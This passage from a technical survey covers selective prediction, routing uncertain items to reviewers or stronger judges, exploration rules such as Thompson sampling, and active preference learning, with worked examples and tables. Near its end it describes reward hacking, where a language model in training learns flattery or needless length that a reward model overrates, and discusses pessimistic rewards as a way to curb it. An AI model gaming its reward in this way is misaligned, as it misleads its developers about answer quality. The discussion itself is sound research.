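3. Find the error rate b that solves the equation below.
4. If b is below the target, loosen the threshold to accept more items. Otherwise, tighten it.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, for about log₂ m rounds.

P(at most e errors in n items, if the true error rate is b) = δ

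Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. With 4 errors in 200 accepted items and δ = 0.05, the observed error rate is 2% but the bound b is 4.5%. With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so at the same δ a user needs 59 accepted items without an error to show that the error rate is below 5%.

Each round is another chance for a bad threshold to pass, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of rounds. With 1,000 labelled items there are ten rounds, each with a δ of 0.005, and the number of items rises from 59 to 104. This correction may be slightly too small, because the proof assumes that the user fixed each threshold in advance, although the labels determine which one comes next. Correcting for all 1,000 thresholds that the search might reach would raise the number to 194.

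Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the photographs. With a target error rate of 1% and a δ of 0.001, the algorithm accepted 79% of the new photographs, and the network misclassified 0.92% of those. The user of a scoring model can apply the same method to any yes-or-no definition of an error, such as "the best candidate is not in the top five".

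As in conformal prediction, the labelled items must be a random sample of the stream the threshold will be applied to, so a change in the mix of requests or in the model breaks the guarantee. The guarantee also fails if the user fits the temperature on the same labels, or tries six uncertainty signals and keeps the best without dividing δ further. It still holds with a poor signal, but few items may qualify, and Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the final bound can be far from the target. Like conformal coverage, the 5% is only an average, so some kinds of question can have far more errors. Users would notice a failure only if they reviewed some accepted items at random.

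### Where a check can change the decision

These rules treat every error alike and ignore what happens after the check. Suppose the chatbot shows the parent one of four answers about the sky, and the answers have independent chances of being good, given by the Platt-scaled values 0.82, 0.73, 0.37 and 0.11. Without a check, the chatbot shows A. If the reviewer checks A and rejects it, the chatbot shows B. If the reviewer checks any other answer and approves it, the chatbot shows that one.

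| Answer checked | Chance that the answer shown is good |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| A | 0.95 |
| B | 0.95 |
| C | 0.89 |
| D | 0.84 |

C's label is the most uncertain of the four, but checking C improves the result only about half as much as checking A or B. This comparison counts only the benefit to the current request. If the chatbot had to show A regardless of the result, no check would improve the answer shown.

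The same reasoning applies when somebody acts on the top k items. A chemist who will make the ten highest-ranked molecules needs to know whether a molecule belongs in the top ten, not whether it belongs in second or sixth place. Membership in the top ten is usually most uncertain for molecules ranked near position ten.

### The boundary of the top k

Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *AcuRank*, use this idea to decide which documents a language model should rank again. The model can read only 20 documents at a time, so it needs several calls to rank a list of 100. AcuRank gives each document a Gaussian distribution over its relevance, starting from the score of a fast search engine, and then repeats these steps:

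1. Find the threshold t at which the documents' probabilities of exceeding t add up to k.
2. Take each document's probability of exceeding t as its probability of belonging in the top k.
3. Send the documents with probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 to the language model, in groups of up to 20 with similar estimates.
4. Update the distributions with TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, treating each group's new order as the result of a game.
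5. Stop when fewer than ten documents are uncertain.

Suppose the scores of the four sky answers each have a standard deviation of 0.4, and k is 2. The threshold is 0.94, and the probabilities are 0.996 for A, 0.95 for B, 0.05 for C and almost 0 for D. Only B and C need another look. There is a 24% chance that A and B are in the wrong order, but both stay in the top two either way. (The approximation is rough for such a short list. C's exact probability is about 0.01.)

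Yoon and colleagues tested the method on 14 search datasets with RankZephyr, a 7-billion-parameter ranking model. Competing methods include sliding windows, which works up the list in overlapping groups, and TourRank, which runs repeated tournaments.

| Method | Calls per query | Average nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original BM25 order | 0 | 0.411 |
| Sliding windows, one pass | 8.8 | 0.543 |
| AcuRank, limited to nine calls | 8.8 | 0.546 |
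| AcuRank | 19.7 | 0.555 |
| Sliding windows, three passes | 26.4 | 0.546 |
| TourRank, ten tournaments | 127.4 | 0.552 |

With the same number of calls, AcuRank's advantage over sliding windows is only 0.003. The advantage grows with more calls, because repeated passes of sliding windows add almost nothing. Part of the gain comes from TrueSkill. A version that ignored uncertainty and always reranked the documents with the highest estimates also gave better results than the two rivals for the number of calls it used, though not as good as AcuRank's. With GPT-4.1 mini as the ranker, AcuRank scored 0.537 and one pass of sliding windows scored 0.534, but AcuRank used more than twice as many calls.

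Like TS-SetRank, AcuRank cannot correct its ranker's consistent mistakes, and it too did worse than the original BM25 order on the Touché dataset.

*Top-k on a Budget* (Oettershagen, 2026) assumes a weak evaluator, which is readily available but gives noisy values, and a strong one, such as an expert, which is scarce but gives exact values. The aim is to find the exact top k items with as few strong evaluations as possible. The method first uses repeated weak evaluations to give each item a range. These ranges must be set so that, with a probability of, say, 95%, every range contains its item's true value.

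Suppose the ranges are 1.6 to 2.4 for A, 1.0 to 2.2 for B, 0.2 to 1.2 for C and −1.4 to −0.6 for D, and k is 2. A simple method rules out D and sends the other three to the expert. Oettershagen's algorithm, ACE, works as follows:

1. Provisionally select the k items with the highest upper limits, here A and B.
2. Find the selected item with the lowest lower limit (B, at 1.0) and the unselected item with the highest upper limit (C, at 1.2).
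3. If the first number is at least as high as the second, stop.
4. Otherwise, send whichever of the two items has the wider range to the expert, replace its range with the exact value, and start again.

The expert therefore sees B first. If its value is 1.5, C cannot overtake it, and one evaluation has settled the top two.

In one test, the task was to find the ten most useful of 100 training documents for a text classifier. On average, the simple method needed 83.5 strong evaluations, ACE needed 33.3, and ACE-W, which also concentrates the weak evaluations on undecided items, needed 29.4. Both evaluators were computer simulations, with 64 rounds for the weak one and 8,192 for the strong one.

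Scoring models fit the assumptions less well, because the weak evaluator's errors must average out to zero for every item, and a model that underrates rhymed answers will do so however often the user asks it. Conformal intervals would cover such errors, but covering all 100 items at once with 95% probability requires 99.95% coverage for each interval, which takes at least 1,999 labelled examples.

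Certifying the exact top k can also waste strong evaluations. Oettershagen proves that, in the worst case, the number of strong evaluations any method needs grows with the number of items nearly tied at the boundary. But if the tenth item is worth 0.701 and the eleventh 0.700, choosing the wrong one loses only 0.001 in value. A user who cares about the total value of the selected items should stop once the possible loss is small, even if it is still unclear which items belong in the top k.

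### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

The stronger evaluator can also be a language model. Xu and colleagues combined a fast reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before choosing the better of two answers. The reward model reads both answers together and estimates the gap between their qualities. Its uncertainty is:

u = √(1 + λ·φᵀΣφ)

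Here φ is a list of features calculated from the reward model's last hidden state, λ is a scaling factor, and Σ is the inverse of a matrix built from the training pairs, much like the one in the last-layer Laplace approximation. The uncertainty is about 1 for pairs like those in the training data and higher for unfamiliar ones. Pairs with uncertainty above a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1.

This method is not strictly post hoc, because Xu and colleagues trained the reward model for the purpose. They used about 6,800 preference pairs, a special output layer and a constraint on some of its weights. The changes reduced accuracy only slightly (87.3% on RewardBench, compared with 87.7% for an ordinary version), but someone with a finished reward model would have to retrain it to add them.

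This routing was compared with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. RM-Bench is a harder test, in which wrong answers often have the more attractive style.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
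| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The judge alone scored 92.3% on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench. Sending the judge the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs therefore achieved 86% of the possible gain on RewardBench.

The judge takes longer over uncertain pairs, so two routing methods that make the same number of calls can take different amounts of time. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds, about as long as sending a random 42.5%. Routing by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy, 90.6% compared with 89.1%. Random routing is a weak baseline, though, and a harder test would be to compare against sending the pairs with the smallest predicted gap, which requires no special training.

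Xu and colleagues also used the combined system to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the model's win rate was 28.1% when it was trained with the reward model alone. The win rate rose to 29.8% when the judge also received 18.3% of the pairs, chosen by uncertainty, and to 28.5% when it received 17.5%, chosen at random. On MT-Bench, another test, the best runs with each selection method both scored 7.71 out of 10. Differences this small could be due to chance.

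### Guarantees for language-model judges

The routing threshold in this system comes with no promise about the final error rate. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, provide one for language models that compare two answers:

P(judge agrees with the human majority, given that it is confident enough) ≥ 1 − α

This holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of labelled examples. A cheap judge evaluates each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to a stronger judge, and if the last judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. To measure confidence, the system prompts each judge five times, each time with example verdicts from a different human annotator, and averages the resulting probabilities.

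They use the same binomial bound as Geifman and El-Yaniv but without dividing δ. They test the strictest threshold first, then looser ones in a fixed order, and stop at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. For an error target of 10% and a δ of 0.1, the first threshold must accept at least 22 examples to be able to pass, even if none is an error.

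The table shows the results for 1,000 random splits of the data. A split counts as a success if agreement reached the target on the examples not used to choose the thresholds. At least 90% of splits should succeed.

| Task and target | Way of choosing the threshold | Coverage | Successful splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% agreement | Cascade with the guarantee | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Summaries, 90% agreement | GPT-4, observed error rate only | 57.7% | 47.5% |
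| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | Cascade with the guarantee | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | GPT-4, observed error rate only | 60.9% | 54.4% |

Choosing the threshold from the observed error rate missed the target about half the time, with almost the same coverage. Taking GPT-4's stated confidence at face value did even worse on the chatbot answers, meeting the target only 0.1% of the time. The guarantee also held when the labelled and new answers came from different chatbots, although the kinds of questions stayed the same. With five prompts per judge, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much on the chatbot answers as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. Using one prompt per judge cut the cost to 0.66 times that of asking GPT-4, and coverage fell only to 60.9%.

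A model that judges factual answers may be uncertain only because it lacks information. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If its entropy is above one threshold, it searches the web and decides again. If its entropy is then above a second threshold, it gives no verdict. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers, with an error target of 20%.

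| Dataset | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Average error with search | Coverage with search, fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 16% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 18% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 18% | 30% |

A 20% error rate is high for checking facts. With a target error rate of 5%, coverage was 12% on TriviaQA and rounded to zero on the other three datasets.

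The last column has the strict guarantee. Badshah and colleagues search up to a million pairs of thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples, and do not correct for the search in their main results. They argue that the full correction is far too strict because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same items, and that errors stayed below the target anyway. But those errors are averages over 100 splits. With an average of 18% and a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points, some splits probably exceeded the 20% target, and the guarantee allows no more than 5% of them to do so. A user could avoid the correction by choosing the pair of thresholds on half of the labelled examples and testing only that pair on the other half.

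### When the reviewer is no better

All this routing assumes that the reviewer does better than the model on the particular items sent:

errors removed = items sent × (reviewer's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

Suppose the model is right on 55% of the 200 pairs it finds hardest, and a judge is right on 92% of all pairs. If the judge were equally accurate on these 200, sending them to the judge would remove 74 errors. But if people disagree about most of these pairs and the judge matches the majority only 60% of the time, review would remove only 10. Cascades based on grouping loss also gain little when the larger model repeats the smaller one's mistakes.

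Xu and colleagues' results mostly support the assumption. On RewardBench, sending the 274 most uncertain pairs to the judge added roughly one correct verdict for every five calls, compared with one for every 20 when the judge saw every pair. These figures are estimates because the published averages weight four categories equally. As the share of pairs sent rose from 24.1% to 42.5%, the gain fell to about one for every 18 calls.

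The safety questions are an exception. Random routing at the highest rate raised accuracy there from 89.4% to 91.6%, but routing by uncertainty raised it only to 90.0%. The reward model must have been confident about many of the safety pairs that the judge could have corrected.

Xu and colleagues chose u because they expected a judge to help little where human preferences are divided. Jung and colleagues' data show that such items do reach the reviewer. They asked three to five people about each chatbot pair and measured the share who sided with the majority. It was 90.2% for the pairs their system judged and 81.5% for those it declined. Random choices would give between 69% and 75%, so the declined pairs were closer to chance. The system's uncertainty about these pairs is justified, but a single human reviewer would often disagree with the majority too.

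Letting the judge search for new information can help when another opinion does not. When Badshah and colleagues asked the judge to reconsider its verdict without searching, coverage on HotpotQA rose only from 5% to 7%, while searching raised it to 74%. They credit the evidence, but in another of their controls, giving the judge the search prompt with no results in it raised coverage to 57%, so the wording of the prompt may have mattered more than the evidence. Searching also made the judge less certain about 14% to 29% of the answers, depending on the dataset.

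Before building a routing system, a user can test the assumption that reviewers judge the most uncertain items better than the model does. Several people label about a hundred of these items, and the user counts how often the model and one additional reviewer each match the majority label. If the reviewer does no better than the model, people should review other items instead.

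## Taking the top ranks or testing the uncertain ones

Checking one item can also improve decisions about unchecked items, because its label may show where the scoring model is wrong. A user may therefore pick an item because it now looks like one of the best candidates (exploitation) or because of what they would learn from its label (exploration). Exploitation and exploration often select different items, and the review budget has to cover both.

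### When a label pays for itself

Suppose a chemist can test one molecule a day and wants as many successes as possible. Molecules of a familiar kind succeed 60% of the time. Molecules of an unfamiliar kind either all succeed or all fail, and the chemist considers both equally likely. With one day left, the familiar kind is the better choice, because it gives 0.6 expected successes and the unfamiliar kind gives 0.5. With ten days left, it is better to start with the unfamiliar kind and switch back if it fails:

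0.5 + 9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 7.7

Testing only familiar molecules gives 6 expected successes. Testing an unfamiliar molecule on the first day lowers the expected number of successes by 0.1 that day and raises it by 0.2 on each of the other nine days. The gain comes entirely from being able to change the plan after seeing the first result. If the chemist had to order all ten molecules in advance, choosing unfamiliar ones would give 5 expected successes, compared with 6 for familiar ones.

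If only successes count, exploration has no value in the last round. The expected number of successes is the sum of the chosen items' probabilities of success, so choosing the items with the highest probabilities maximizes it, however uncertain those probabilities are.

When the scoring model is frozen, new labels don't change its scores. Testing uncertain items therefore helps only if the user changes something else in response to the labels, such as a correction added to the scores, the threshold for review or the rule that chooses the items.

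### Rules for choosing

Suppose a model estimates the quality of three items as 0.90 ± 0.02 for P, 0.85 ± 0.10 for Q and 0.60 ± 0.30 for R, where the second number is the standard deviation. Greedy choice takes P, the item with the highest estimate. The simplest way to add exploration is to make the greedy choice 90% of the time, for example, and pick any item at random the other 10%. Softmax sampling draws an item with probabilities given by the softmax of the estimates. To fill a batch, the user removes each drawn item and draws again, as in the Plackett-Luce model.

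These rules ignore the standard deviations. The upper confidence bound includes them:

upper confidence bound = estimate + λ × standard deviation

*Steering an Active Learning Workflow Towards Novel Materials Discovery via Queue Prioritization* (Schwarting, Ward and colleagues, 2025) calls ranking by the estimate alone "exploit-only" and ranking by the uncertainty alone "explore-only". The number λ sets the balance between them.

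Thompson sampling draws one random value from each item's distribution and takes the item with the highest draw. TS-SetRank chooses documents to judge again this way. With an ensemble, the user can pick one member at random and take the item it scores highest. Another common rule, expected improvement, calculates the average amount by which an item would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

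| Rule | P (0.90 ± 0.02) | Q (0.85 ± 0.10) | R (0.60 ± 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Upper confidence bound, λ = 1 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Upper confidence bound, λ = 2 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Expected improvement on 0.90 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Random share of 10% | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Softmax sampling, temperature 0.1 | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Thompson sampling | 58% | 27.5% | 14.5% |

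The percentages are each item's chance of being chosen. In the other rows, the user takes the item with the largest number. P ranks first on the estimate alone, Q ranks first when one standard deviation is added, and R ranks first when two are added. Q overtakes P at λ = 0.625, and R overtakes Q at λ = 1.25, so the choice of item can depend entirely on the λ that the user sets.

Softmax sampling has a 3% chance of picking R, and Thompson sampling has a 14.5% chance. If R's standard deviation were only 0.02, the softmax chance would stay the same, but the Thompson chance would fall to practically zero, because Thompson sampling explores R only while R's quality is uncertain.

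Every rule that uses the standard deviation assumes that a label can reduce it. If the 0.30 for R came from disagreement among reviewers, an upper confidence bound with λ = 2 would keep sending R to them even though their labels would add little information.

### What entropy looks for

The item whose yes-or-no label has the highest entropy is the one whose chance of being good is closest to 50%. A reviewer who always checks that item will spend time on matters of taste, because entropy is high whatever the reason for the doubt. Information gain instead measures how much the label is expected to reduce the model's uncertainty about how to score items. With an ensemble, it is the mutual information between the label and the identity of the correct member.

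Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions*, derive a related formula. It gives the expected fall in the squared error of the predictions for all remaining items, after a check shows whether one item is a success:

improvement = r(1 − r) × average of (p⁺ − p⁻)²

Here r is the checked item's chance of success. For each remaining item, p⁺ is its chance of success if the checked item succeeds, and p⁻ is its chance of success if the checked item fails.

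Suppose a reviewer can ask one more person whether A or B is the better explanation of the sky, which is a matter of taste. Each answer has a 50% chance, and neither would change any other prediction, so the improvement is 0.25 × 0 = 0. The reviewer could instead check a rhymed answer that has a 20% chance of being good. If a good result would raise the chance for other rhymed answers to 60% and a bad result would lower it to 10%, the improvement for those answers is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. Choosing by entropy would still select the question about A and B, because its entropy is 0.69 nats and the rhymed answer's is 0.50.

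The average covers all the remaining items, so if only one in a hundred is a rhymed answer, the improvement falls to 0.0004, and we would probably learn more from checking a more common kind of answer. By the same formula, a failed test can be worth the effort, because p⁻ can differ from the earlier prediction as much as p⁺ does.

### Choosing which preferences to collect

Information can be real and still be useless for the decision at hand. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, found this in an early experiment on collecting comparisons for a reward model. For each prompt, the small language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers, and a rule chose two of them to compare. A simulator built on the larger Gemini Pro then picked the better one. After every 32 comparisons, the experimenters updated the reward model, a small head on a frozen copy of Gemini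 Nano. They tested four rules:

- Passive choice takes two answers at random.
- Softmax sampling favours answers with high scores from a single head.
- The information-seeking rule takes the pair whose preference probability varies most across an ensemble of ten heads.
- Double Thompson sampling picks one of the ten heads at random and takes its favourite answer, then draws heads again until one has a different favourite.

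The reward model chose the best of 100 answers to each new prompt, and performance was measured by how often the simulator preferred that choice to an ordinary Gemini Nano answer. The information-seeking rule did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which did best overall. To match the performance that passive choice reached with 30,000 comparisons, double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth as many.

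Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the information-seeking rule keeps refining its estimates for answers that earlier comparisons have shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling usually explores only answers that at least one head ranks first. The size of the saving may differ with people, because the simulator was a reward model and may have been easier to imitate than they are.

A reward model that has to order every pair correctly needs a different rule, because the poor answers count too. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend asking about pairs whose order is still undecided. They put a confidence interval around the score gap of each pair and calculate:

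remaining uncertainty = half the width of the interval − size of the estimated gap

This is positive only if the interval includes zero. The table shows three invented pairs.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Interval | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.50 | 0.50 to 2.50 | −0.50 |
| F | 0.20 | −0.30 to 0.70 | 0.30 |
| G | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 | −0.03 |

A user who chooses by the widest interval asks about E, and one who chooses by the smallest gap asks about G, although the order is already clear in both cases. Under Zhao and Jun's rule, the user asks about F.

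They prove that the difference can be large. In their example, d comparisons are unrelated, and the true gap is 1 in all but one, where it is a small number ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, choosing the widest interval takes about d/ε² labels to get every order right, because it spreads labels over all d comparisons until the hardest one is settled. Their rule takes about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200.

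Zhao and Jun also tested the rule on a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic, training a linear head on the frozen language model Gemma 2. D-optimal design, a classical method that chooses pairs to reduce the overall uncertainty about the head's weights, learned quickly at first but slowly after that. Choosing the smallest gap started slowly but almost caught up with their rule, which had the highest accuracy. They also used the trained heads to pick the best of eight answers, and two larger reward models scored the picks. The heads trained with their rule did better than those trained with any of the five competing methods, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

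The theory assumes that no true gap is exactly zero. If people really are split evenly between two answers, the interval will keep including zero however many labels are collected, and the rule will keep calling for more labels. A user would need to limit the number of labels per pair, or the labeling budget will still go to matters of taste.

### Finding rare items

The answer also depends on whether the user wants the items or a better model. *FunnelAL* (Rostami and Goodwin, 2026) describes a system for finding all the pictures of one class in a large collection, starting with one example of the class and one other picture. In each round, the system retrains a ranking network on the labels so far and asks a person to label a new batch, usually of 20 pictures.

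At first the system shows only the top-ranked pictures. Once fewer than 70% of the pictures in the last three batches belong to the class, it switches to a mix of 60% top-ranked pictures and 40% uncertain ones, meaning those whose predicted chance of belonging to the class is closest to 50%. Rostami and Goodwin compared this with two simpler versions. The table shows the share of the class that each version found within the same labelling budget.

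| Collection | Top ranks, then a mixture | Top ranks only | Uncertain pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use from the air | 99.3% | 99.5% | 55.0% |
| Bird species | 93.9% | 93.9% | 61.9% |
| Aircraft models | 83.8% | 83.4% | 60.7% |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 81.8% | 82.2% | 53.7% |
| Sites in satellite images | 44.4% | 45.4% | 28.3% |

Exploring some of the time made almost no difference to the number of finds, but exploring all the time greatly reduced it. Mixing exploration with greedy choice as early as possible slowed discovery slightly on the first three collections. Greedy choice may do well here partly because it also ends up collecting varied examples. When the top-ranked pictures run out of true members of the class, the next batch contains mistakes, and labeling them corrects the ranking.

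On iNaturalist, the largest collection, choosing the most uncertain pictures from the whole pool produced a better final classifier than FunnelAL, even though it found less of the class (51.4% against 81.8%). Rostami and Goodwin measured the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed pictures and false alarms. The first method had an F1 of 0.726, and FunnelAL had 0.581.

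A method called PF-MA did well on both measures. It first selects pictures that its classifier predicts to be in the class, starting with the most ambiguous. Like double Thompson sampling, it explores among the likely candidates. On iNaturalist it found 83.9% of the class and had an F1 of 0.715, though it found the pictures more slowly than FunnelAL.

F1 comparisons depend on how the experimenters train the classifier. In the main tests, they treated a random sample of unlabelled pictures as if none belonged to the class, which penalises a method that leaves many true members unlabelled. When they trained only on labelled pictures, the F1 of uncertainty sampling on the land-use images rose from 0.765 to 0.953, about the same as FunnelAL's 0.951.

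Zhang and colleagues replayed eight published perturbation screens, in which biologists alter genes in cells to look for a desired effect, and found that the best fixed rule varied from screen to screen. They counted an alteration as a hit if its effect was among the strongest 5%. In the NK screen, the best of the eleven methods found only 13.0% of the hits, compared with 11.7% for random choice, and several did worse than random.

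They explain this by how strongly the hits cluster. They calculated the hit rate among the nearest neighbours of each hit and divided it by the overall hit rate. This ratio ranged from 0.83 to 6.27 across the screens, and screens with a higher ratio tended to show a larger advantage over random choice. In a simulation, they reassigned the same outcomes among the same candidates. When the hits were scattered almost at random, every method did about as well as random choice.

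This agrees with their formula, because if hits are scattered at random, labelling one item does not change the prediction for any other. Before deciding to explore, a user can check for clustering by labelling a random sample and seeing whether items similar to a hit are hits more often than the rest. With a 5% hit rate, 400 labels would include about 20 hits, enough to notice strong clustering but not weak.

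Some reported successes provide little evidence about exploration because they lack a suitable comparison. Schwarting and colleagues used a model to reorder a queue of computer-generated molecules for carbon-capture materials. An average of 604 of 1,000 candidates met the targets, compared with 281 when the computer processed candidates in the order it generated them. The baseline used no ranking, so the gain could have come from exploitation alone.

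In *A closed-loop framework for perovskite precursor additive discovery*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used expected improvement to choose additives for solar cells. The first additive lowered the average efficiency to 16.8%, compared with 19.3% without an additive. After they added this result to the model's data, the next two choices reached 20.1% and 20.9%. The model may have learned from the failure, but experts also screened its suggestions, and the study didn't compare expected improvement with another selection rule.

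### Correcting a frozen scorer

Labels can improve later choices even if the user never seeks out uncertain items. In October 2026, Hong and Zhang (2026), in *Historical-Feature Residual Adaptation for Sequential Screening*, reported an experiment that left the weights of a published scoring model unchanged and learned a correction to its scores. They replayed 20 gene screens from 15 sources, with a budget of 1,000 tests per screen in ten batches of 100. The procedure for each batch after the first was as follows:

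1. Score all the untested genes and add the correction learned so far.
2. Take the 100 genes with the highest totals and record their uncorrected scores.
3. Reveal the results and pair each hit with each non-hit from the same batch.
4. Fit the correction again on all the pairs so far.

The correction is a weighted sum of 74 features of each gene, calculated from earlier screens. The loss for one pair, apart from a term that keeps the weights small, is:

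loss = log(1 + exp(−(recorded gap + correction gap)))

The recorded gap is the hit's score minus the non-hit's score, divided by a fixed scale, and the correction gap is the difference the correction adds. A pair influences the weights with a strength of 0.12 if the original model placed the hit 2 points ahead and 0.88 if it placed the hit 2 points behind, so the correction learns mostly from pairs the original model ranked wrongly.

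| Method | Share of hits found |
|---|---|
| Published scoring model | 22.6% |
| Correction to the scores from before any results | 25.0% |
| New ranking learned from the labels and the same features | 25.7% |
| Logistic regression, tuned on other screens | 26.4% |
| Correction to the model's current scores | 28.6% |

The published model already takes test results as input and adjusts its scores without changing its weights, so the rise from 22.6% to 28.6% comes on top of that adjustment. The correction takes time to help, and logistic regression was ahead between 200 and 400 tests.

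Keeping the original model does not always help, however. On 21 further tasks, with a random forest as the original model, the correction raised the share of hits from 17.2% to 20.0%, but a new ranking learned from the labels reached 20.2%. In both experiments, the correction always selected the items with the highest scores. Hong and Zhang did not compare it with a rule that selects uncertain items, so their results show that using the labels helps, but not whether exploration would help further.

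Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest how much it might add. Their method also adds a learned correction to predicted probabilities, but it retrains the underlying model in each round. In one screen, choosing by predicted probability alone found an average of 254 hits. A correction trained only on the hits in each batch raised this to 361, and including the estimated value of later finds raised it to 367. Across the four screens compared, the correction for current hits accounted for 72% to 95% of the total gain.

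On all four screens, giving later hits their full weight did worse than ignoring them. Full weight is correct in theory, because a hit in the last round counts as much as one in the first. But the method must estimate the value of later hits from very little data, and errors in that estimate can lead to poor choices about what to test now.

### Adding or subtracting uncertainty

Exploration rules add uncertainty to a score. If a rule chooses an overrated item, a reviewer labels it and the estimate comes down. Developers who train a language model with a reward model often subtract uncertainty instead, because if the language model learns to produce an overrated answer, there is usually no label to correct the mistake, and training makes similar answers more common.

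Training also leads the language model to such mistakes, because the model tries many answers and moves towards those with the highest scores, including answers that the reward model overrates. Developers call the result reward hacking, where the scores rise but the true quality stays the same or falls. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) mentions flattery and unnecessary length as known examples.

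They derive an optimistic and a pessimistic reward from closely related formulas. If the uncertainty about the reward follows a bell curve, the results are:

optimistic reward = estimate + variance / (2β)

pessimistic reward = estimate − variance / (2β)

In ordinary training, β sets the strength of a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting version. For the pessimistic reward, Hahami and colleagues imagine an opponent who can replace the reward distribution with a worse one, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. They use the same β for both for simplicity, although the two could differ.

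With β = 0.1, the pessimistic rewards of P, Q and R are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.15, and the optimistic rewards are 0.90, 0.90 and 1.05. R therefore ranks first for labeling and last for training. A developer can use both policies by collecting labels optimistically, updating the reward model and then training the language model pessimistically.

The general formula for the pessimistic reward does not need a bell curve:

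pessimistic reward = −β log(average of exp(−reward / β))

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. The table compares several ways to combine the scores.

| Method | Combined reward |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 |
| General formula, β = 1 | 0.18 |
| General formula, β = 0.1 | −0.84 |
| Lowest score | −1.00 |
| Bell-curve formula, β = 0.1 | −2.60 |

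The general formula approaches the average as β increases and the lowest score as β falls towards zero. Developers had already used the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The bell-curve formula can be far too pessimistic. In this example, its result is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the shape of the distribution.

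They cite earlier experiments in which pessimism reduced reward hacking. They also cite a finding that members of an ensemble can share the same faults, and the formula subtracts little or nothing for these shared faults.

### Errors the model is sure about

The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose item S has an estimate of 0.20 ± 0.02, but its true quality is 0.95. Greedy choice skips S because its estimate is low. The upper confidence bound skips it for every value of λ, because P has a higher estimate and the same standard deviation. Thompson sampling would almost never choose it.

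Entropy and information gain do no better. If the model gives an item a 1% chance of success, the factor r(1 − r) in Zhang and colleagues' formula is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an item with an even chance, so the item gets a low priority unless its label would greatly change the other predictions. All these calculations use the model's probabilities, so any errors in those probabilities carry over. For instance, every member of an ensemble may give a low score to a harmful post written in new slang, and the post will then be in neither the top ranks nor the uncertain cases.

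Labels collected this way cannot reveal the problem either, because the system under evaluation determines which items get labelled. Statisticians call these selective labels. If reviewers check the 500 posts with the highest scores and find that 450 are harmful, they learn that 90% of these alarms were justified, but nothing about harmful posts with low scores. A correction fitted to these labels may therefore be based on no examples of the slang.

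Dwaracherla and colleagues give an example of a lasting error of this sort. For one prompt, the simulator chose one answer over another 57.5% of the time. The reward model trained with softmax sampling still ranked the wrong answer higher after 40,000 comparisons. The model trained with double Thompson sampling also ranked it higher at times, but its interval always included the right order, and it eventually corrected the error. Exploration helped because the model's estimate was uncertain, and would not have helped if all ten heads had assigned a high probability to the wrong order.

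Labels on similar items can sometimes raise the rank of a hit that the model had scored too low. In one of Zhang and colleagues' screens, their method found 85 hits in all five runs with a learned correction and in none without it. When the method chose these hits, their average rank was 17 with the correction and 9,780 without it. Zhang and colleagues selected these 85 hits because the correction had succeeded on them, so the example shows that a correction can recover items with very low scores, but not how often it does. A correction would probably still miss a hit unlike anything already tested.

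Simulations can make this problem look smaller than it is. Rostami and Goodwin's runs ended early if the system had found every picture in the class, which the computer could check against the stored labels. They acknowledge that a system in real use has no such signal. When its batches stop turning up members of the class, it may have found them all, or the rest may have scores too low to enter any batch.

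### Checking items at random

To measure the errors a model is sure about, reviewers have to check some items regardless of their scores. Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts. Reviewers check the 500 with the highest scores and the 300 most uncertain, leaving 99,200. They check 200 of the unreviewed posts at random and find nothing harmful.

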